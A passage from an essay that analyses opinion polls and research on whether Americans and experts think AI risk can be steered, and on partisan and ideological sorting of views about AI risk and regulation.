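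Many people have probably not thought about these questions long enough to give consistent answers. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intelligent that humans could not control it (Android Central, *AI can do a lot of things*, 2025). At least 24% must therefore have called both outcomes likely.

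### Whether people think AI can be steered

Pollsters rarely measure fatalism about AI directly by asking whether people think anyone can change its course. The closest figures come from the Future of Life Institute, which found that Americans saw the development of advanced AI as inevitable, yet nearly three-quarters of them wanted it to be slow and heavily regulated. Those answers are consistent, and not fatalistic, if people think that advanced AI will come eventually but that its speed and safety are still undecided.

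*Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in May, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would certainly or probably not ensure the proper use of AI. This result measures what people expect the government to do, not what they think it could do. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many Americans therefore seem to want something they don't expect to get, much as MIRI campaigns for a treaty it doesn't expect governments to sign.

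Some people do sound fatalistic. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told AP in an interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One driver can't stop self-driving trucks, but he might still vote for a law that would. In POLITICO's poll, 17% of people said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Those who also saw no use in a pause would come closest to the fatalism that campaigners are accused of, but the overall totals don't show how many there were.

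### Ideological sorting

Opinions on separate questions can become linked, so that a person's answer to one helps predict the rest, which political scientists call ideological sorting. This can happen even if total support for each opinion stays the same. Suppose that half of 100 people fear AI and half want it regulated, with 25 people holding each of the four combinations of views. Some people with mixed views then change their minds, until 45 people both fear AI and want it regulated, 45 do neither, and 5 hold each of the two mixed combinations. Polls on each question will still show an even split, but people who fear AI and people who don't will agree about regulation much less often.

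In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) warn that separate beliefs could become bundled together among people who work on AI ethics and on alignment. They examined what the two communities write about each other and did not conduct a survey. In the stereotype, ethics researchers care about present harms such as biased decisions, and believe that developers are free to choose what they build. Alignment researchers care about extinction, and believe that competition and geopolitics partly determine the future. Each stereotype thus combines a concern about certain harms with a belief about what people can change.

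Bristow and colleagues argue that the stereotype hides a good deal of agreement. Both communities think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same regulations. They disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, but many researchers fit neither description. Sorting would make it harder for the two sides to cooperate because it removes "surprising validators", people on one side who agree with the other on some point and can explain it to their own side. One example is Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan but signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

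The surveys show little sorting of experts into camps so far. Many of Field's experts held views from both of his clusters, and many of the researchers who told AI Impacts that AI was dangerous did not want it slowed. Amadori and colleagues divide experts into three doctrines but accept that many hedge between them. However, sorting happens over time, and these surveys can't show whether it has begun because they asked different people different questions.

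There is more sign of a partisan split among voters. In July 2023, three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, Axios reported. In December 2025, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favour rapid development. Yet in a Fox News poll conducted around the start of March 2026, 58% of Republicans were very or extremely concerned that AI would take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. Voters had not yet divided by party into those who feared AI and those who wanted it developed quickly.

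By October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI in a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Trump had called the warnings a hoax since the earlier Fox poll, and some Republicans may have adopted his view. But Fox had asked about AI taking control and Ipsos asked about extinction, so part of the change may come from the different questions.

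Voters do not appear to have divided much by party over AI risk. In POLITICO's September poll, 17% of Trump's 2024 voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the same share as among Harris's voters. The Blaze also reports that 44% of Trump's voters wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue.
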